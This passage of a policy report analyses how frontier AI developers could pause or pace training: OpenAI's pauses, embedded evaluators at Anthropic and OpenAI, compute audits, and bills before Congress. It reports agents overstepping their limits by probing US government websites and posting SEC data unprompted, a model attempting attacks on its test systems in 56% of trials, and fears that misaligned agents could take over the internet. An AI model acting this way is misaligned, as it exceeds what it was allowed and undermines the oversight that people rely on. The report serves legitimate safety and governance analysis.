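The timing makes a shortage of compute an unlikely explanation for the pause. OpenAI restarted its largest run six days before releasing Astra, just when it was about to need more chips for customers. A few weeks' delay would also have saved very little compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars it has committed to infrastructure. OpenAI may have wanted rules that would burden smaller competitors, which is harder to rule out, but it had not obtained such rules from the federal government by late September. President Trump said then that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training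 of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

### Was two weeks long enough?

OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra behaved much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests tempted each model to attack the systems around it instead of completing a very difficult task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's improved alignment to several long-running projects, so the pause explains at most part of the improvement.

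Ajeya Cotra of METR spent six days at OpenAI with two other researchers investigating the breach. She told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments was a "losing battle", because in six months the agents would be much more capable and might still have the same motives. By that reasoning, developers can fix a particular weakness during a short pause, but may have to pause again as their models improve.

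OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, just after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. According to Condon, the company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected further pauses. The incidents show that OpenAI restarted its largest run before it had dealt with everything its agents had been doing. They do not prove that the safeguards introduced in August failed, because they had happened over the summer.

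Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses "a good first step". He told Nolan that companies also needed predictable slowdowns that others could verify, and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that a pause should last as long as a developer needs to meet a reasonable safety standard. In her view, two weeks could be enough, but outsiders would need to know the standard to judge.

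### Rivals' speed and the cost of falling behind

Anthropic did not pause training when OpenAI did in August, which gives some support to the first premise of the argument from rivals, that rivals will carry on regardless. But Anthropic had already slowed part of its own training, so OpenAI probably lost less ground to it than the length of the pause would suggest.

OpenAI apparently made its decision without that reassurance. It restarted its largest run three days before Anthropic disclosed its own pause. Altman wrote on X that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would act on its own in the meantime. At least one developer has therefore chosen to slow some of its most important training without a promise from its rivals.

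The second premise is that a developer would lose its position by holding back. Tech Brew (2026) described Anthropic in August as ascendant and OpenAI as visibly strained, so OpenAI did not have a comfortable commercial lead to protect it. It still released a leading model in September and matched its closest rival in November, despite having paused twice. This is good evidence that not every slowdown is ruinous, but it does not show that OpenAI could pause for six months without losing its position. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a longer pause could erase an entire lead, while one better training run may make up for a two-week loss.

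A single case also cannot separate the effect of the pause from the effects of Astra's quality, Anthropic's own delays and the industry-wide alarm that summer. It cannot show how rivals with no incidents of their own to worry about would respond to a developer that slowed down for months.

Anthropic's delay in November comes closer to testing what a developer loses by slowing down alone. It applies to pre-training, which OpenAI did not say it had stopped, and Amodei said that no specific incident prompted it. The delay runs until January and will last longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Rivals learned of it while it was under way, so they can choose whether to slow down, carry on or try to take advantage. Anthropic's next model, and what its competitors release before it, will be better evidence of the effects of slowing down alone than OpenAI's August pause.

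## Making restraint mutual and checkable

A developer that slows down alone has to guess what its rivals will do. Slowing down would be much less dangerous if each developer could see that the others were holding back, and if cheating gained a developer little.

Fast detection helps with both. Suppose all developers agree to work at half speed and one secretly carries on at full speed. Each month it gains half a month of progress on the others. If the others find out after six months, it is three months ahead, which may be as large as the gap between the leading American companies. If they find out after two weeks, it is one week ahead, and they can speed up again.

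### Reassurance and costly signals

In international relations, reassurance means convincing a rival that you will not exploit its restraint. Promises alone provide little reassurance, because a company that meant to cheat would make the same promises. A costly signal is an action that is much harder for an insincere party to take than for a sincere one, so it gives a rival some evidence of the party's intentions.

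Suppose a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be sincere about slowing down or planning to race. If both kinds of company would sign a public statement, a signature leaves the probability of sincerity at 50%. But suppose 90% of sincere companies would let inspectors in and only 30% of insincere ones would. A company that admits inspectors is then 75% likely to be sincere (0.45 out of 0.60).

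In the assurance game with the illustrative payoffs given earlier, a developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. If sincere rivals hold back, a 75% chance that the rival is sincere is enough. It is not enough in the harsher version, where a developer that holds back alone is ruined and the threshold is 80%.

Admitting inspectors works as a signal because inspections mostly hurt a company with something to hide. A large gift to charity would reveal little about a company's plans, because it would be equally expensive for both kinds of company.

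### What the companies have proposed

By this standard, "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' statement of 28 July, was an easy signal to send. Its signatories came from companies that compete fiercely, and included Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

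The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause, though they were worried about how the technology was advancing. He thought the companies wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support. Developers learned from the statement that many people at rival companies shared their worries, which may have raised their trust a little, but they learned nothing about one another's training runs.

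Dario Amodei's September essay was more specific. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
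3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

He wrote that the steps need not come strictly in this order. He considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and they were the only step he committed Anthropic to taking on its own.

In his November essay, Amodei turned to legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants the law to require:

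- **Risk assessment:** a company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or begins using one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing:** government agencies or licensed outsiders test every frontier model, and the government can block its release or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier developer must admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement:** developers must not let AI improve itself without people involved. One way to slow this down is a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build its successors.
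- **Pacing:** a rule moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Only the last two limit speed directly. The testing principle would also set rules for a power the government already has. According to Nolan, by July the Trump administration had used export controls to take two Anthropic models out of use for several weeks and had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Amodei wants such decisions to follow a defined process instead of "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

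Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting that model do research to improve later ones. This restraint is mild at present. Suppose the next model takes 12 weeks to build with the new model's help, and the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one did. The work done with the old model during the two-week wait would have taken about 1.3 weeks with the new one, so the wait delays the next model by only about five days.

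The wait would matter much more if AI-driven research kept accelerating. If each new model made research ten times as fast and could build a successor in one week, the same rule would extend that to nearly three weeks. However, rivals can't see whether Anthropic follows the rule, because compliance depends on which model ran which experiment inside the company.

Anthropic's decision to put off its next training run until January is a more convincing signal, since a company planning to race would not want to lose those weeks. But Anthropic is using the time to protect its weights and improve alignment, both of which can help its business, so the delay is not a pure sacrifice. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the training hasn't started.

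### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of safeguards: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*).

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, so it is fair to call it "morally binding." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

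The signatories include all five of the best-resourced developers, and each can check whether the others have hired auditors. But a company could pass an audit of its safety controls and still double its spending on capability research, because the accord doesn't limit the speed of development. For this reason, the race in Li Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is just as fast with the accord as without it.

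### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had attacked.

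The terms are generous by the industry's standards. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to bank regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside the largest banks.

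Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Rivals can still learn something about a developer's speed under these terms. Despite heavy redactions, METR was able to report in its 5 November assessment that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rivals that trust METR can use this conclusion without learning how Anthropic sped up.

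Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues against relying on METR to check Anthropic. He writes that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. He also questions METR's independence, quoting its statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

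Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic announced the terms. The publication rules address part of his criticism, because METR can now embarrass the company. But they do not give METR the power of a bank examiner, who works for a government the bank cannot dismiss.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is considerably narrower than an employee's.

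Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the people and systems that control them, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

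METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks more like contract work than outside assessment.

Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

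Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is the most serious limit for a rival trying to judge OpenAI's pace. A developer could use such models to race unnoticed, so Transluce's report cannot shorten the detection delay that makes pacing fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In any case, the assignments of OpenAI's assessors concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring rather than OpenAI's pace.

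NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further complaints from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without having been pre-approved by OpenAI, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

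*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it would be a mistake when a developer has broken a promise about speed, because the developer could keep its secret lead for longer.

OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and does not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but reads this framing as a retreat. A weak common standard can do some harm if companies start measuring themselves against it instead of their own promises.

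### Auditing compute

An agreement to slow down needs a number that rivals can compare, not just evaluators' written descriptions of a developer's conduct. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen propose using the share of compute that goes to capability research. Frontier research needs enormous numbers of chips, which are easier to count than ideas and come from a handful of suppliers.

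In one example, a developer that isn't holding back gives 66% of its compute to capability research, including the customer traffic that feeds into training. When it slows down, that share falls to 20% and serving customers takes 51%. Slowing down this way costs less than leaving chips idle, because the developer can sell the compute it no longer uses for research.

Verification takes four steps:

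1. **Log every job.** The company records how many chip-hours each job used, when it ran, on which chips and who started it. Research jobs also need their code and datasets. When a model is in use, the log names the model and counts the tokens, and it includes the transcript unless the company has agreed not to keep the data. Links show which AI agents started a job and which jobs it started in turn.
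2. **Classify the jobs.** The company converts its different chips into a common unit. AI systems and people then separate work that improves capability from work that doesn't, and estimate how much compute sat idle.
3. **Publish the totals.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company discloses its shares, its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that its auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it has classified as not improving capability. Larger projects are more likely to appear in the sample.
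4. **Bring in an auditor.** A third party verifies the disclosure.

If a company had mislabelled 10% of the compute in that category, the random sample of 30 descriptions would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If it had mislabelled 2%, a single report would include one only 45% of the time, but 13 reports over half a year would almost certainly include at least one. Someone would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

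Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these figures where a false statement has consequences. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks required by SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and then moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. A chief executive who could face legal liability for the figures would have a strong reason to check them.

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not hold up in a real slowdown, when companies would have much more reason to cheat. A developer might do research on compute outside its logs, or classify capability research as something else. Either can happen without anyone lying outright, so Dean and Larsen want each company to state explicitly that it does neither. Executives might also deceive the auditor, or employees might deceive the executives.

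Dean and Larsen think additional measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure. If this means six percentage points of total compute, a developer that reported 20% might really be using 26%. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, the developer would work at 63% of its unrestrained speed instead of 55%, gaining about four weeks of progress over a year. That could matter between two companies that are almost level, but it is far less than either could gain by abandoning the agreement.

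Disclosure doesn't limit the speed of capability research unless a rule or an agreement sets a ceiling. A ceiling set as a share of a developer's compute would allow more research as that compute grew. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and cuts capability research from 66 units to 20 to meet a 20% ceiling. If its total compute triples within a year, the ceiling rises to 60 units, almost as much as it used before the cut.

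A ceiling on the absolute amount avoids this problem. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the compute companies can use for internal research. It argues that relying on taxes on AI output, bans on new data centres or six-month training pauses would have serious drawbacks. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a simpler option, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. Governments could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on running models. An auditor would then have much less to classify, because any large training job would break the rule.

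Based on Gan's model, a different way to make racing unrewarding could be for every developer to publish its capability findings at once. Nobody could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace set by a common rule. In practice, releases come late, companies would keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

| Instrument | What rivals can see | What stays hidden | Does it limit speed? |
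|---|---|---|---|
| July statement | Who wants tools for pacing | What the companies are doing | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The promise | Which models do the research | A little now, much more if AI research accelerates |
| White House Accord | Who signed and who hires auditors | The pace of internal development | No |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's conclusions and its opinion of redactions | Evidence in the redacted categories | No, though METR can report on speed |
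| Assessors at OpenAI | Findings within each agreed scope | Internal-only models in Transluce's case, and many conversations with staff | No |
| Audited compute disclosure | The share of compute for capability research, with some error | Details of projects, and any compute outside the logs | Only with a ceiling |

### Competition law

The most direct solution would be for the leading developers to agree on a ceiling. Competition law makes that risky, because competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they produce. A good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that public safety justified its ban on competitive bidding.

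Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't have to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both are right, but about different measures. A company can admit evaluators, publish its compute shares or delay its own training without anyone's agreement. A joint limit on research is much harder to defend under competition law, and even a public offer to slow down if rivals do the same might look to a court like an invitation to collude. A law that set the limit would remove most of the difficulty, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

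### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement also fails if an important developer stays out. Amodei wrote that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, even if the others operate safely. The White House Accord covers only the companies that signed it, so it would not bind a new competitor.

A law can apply to anyone who uses more than a certain amount of compute, including companies founded after it was written. Regulators can also trace large chip purchases, which helps identify newcomers because reaching the frontier takes a great many chips. The threshold would need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers achieve the same capability with less compute.

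### China

American law can't bind Chinese developers, and their progress is the most common objection to slowing down. Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. A shared system for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but preserved each side's deterrent.

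The comparison is imperfect because a satellite can photograph a data centre, as it can a missile silo, but can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a new model. To verify a speed limit, each country would have to let an auditor trusted by the other inspect its logs. The US and Chinese governments have begun work on an easier measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set it up.

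In the meantime, Amodei wants to combine domestic rules with strict export controls on chips, blocks on remote access from China to data centres, and better protection for weights and research secrets. He would also crack down on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei backs three bills on chip controls.

In the basic racing model, a longer lead gives the leader more room for safety, so these measures would make it easier for American companies to slow down. As in the original security dilemma, they would also make a deal with China harder, because China has little reason to trust the restraint of a country that is trying to keep it behind.

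### The charge of self-protection

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can push developers into a race to the bottom, and thinks that a few unrestrained companies competing for customers and investors will produce the worst outcomes. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under rules that the leading company designed.

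Some of Amodei's proposals fit poorly with the charge that he wants protection. As Mowshowitz quotes him, he wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. An incumbent seeking protection would normally ask for a single national rule and immunity for companies that follow it.

Pacing itself is more open to suspicion, because a limit that slows everyone equally keeps the current leader ahead. Mandatory testing also burdens small companies more. If it cost $50 million a year, Anthropic could easily afford it, but a start-up might not survive. Legislators could address both concerns by exempting companies far from the frontier and by limiting the total compute used for research, which would restrain the largest developers most. They could also let a regulator, rather than the companies, choose the evaluators.

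### Bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
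- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to making restraint mutual and checkable, because a speed limit would apply to every covered company at once and the evaluators would answer to the government. Approval before release would do less to slow a race between developers, since they can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

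None of the three is law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have said that AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass, and that Congress probably lacks the votes to override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may be more willing to cooperate, having seen the consequences of doing nothing.

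Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if it became law in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. In September 2026, Amodei worried that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.
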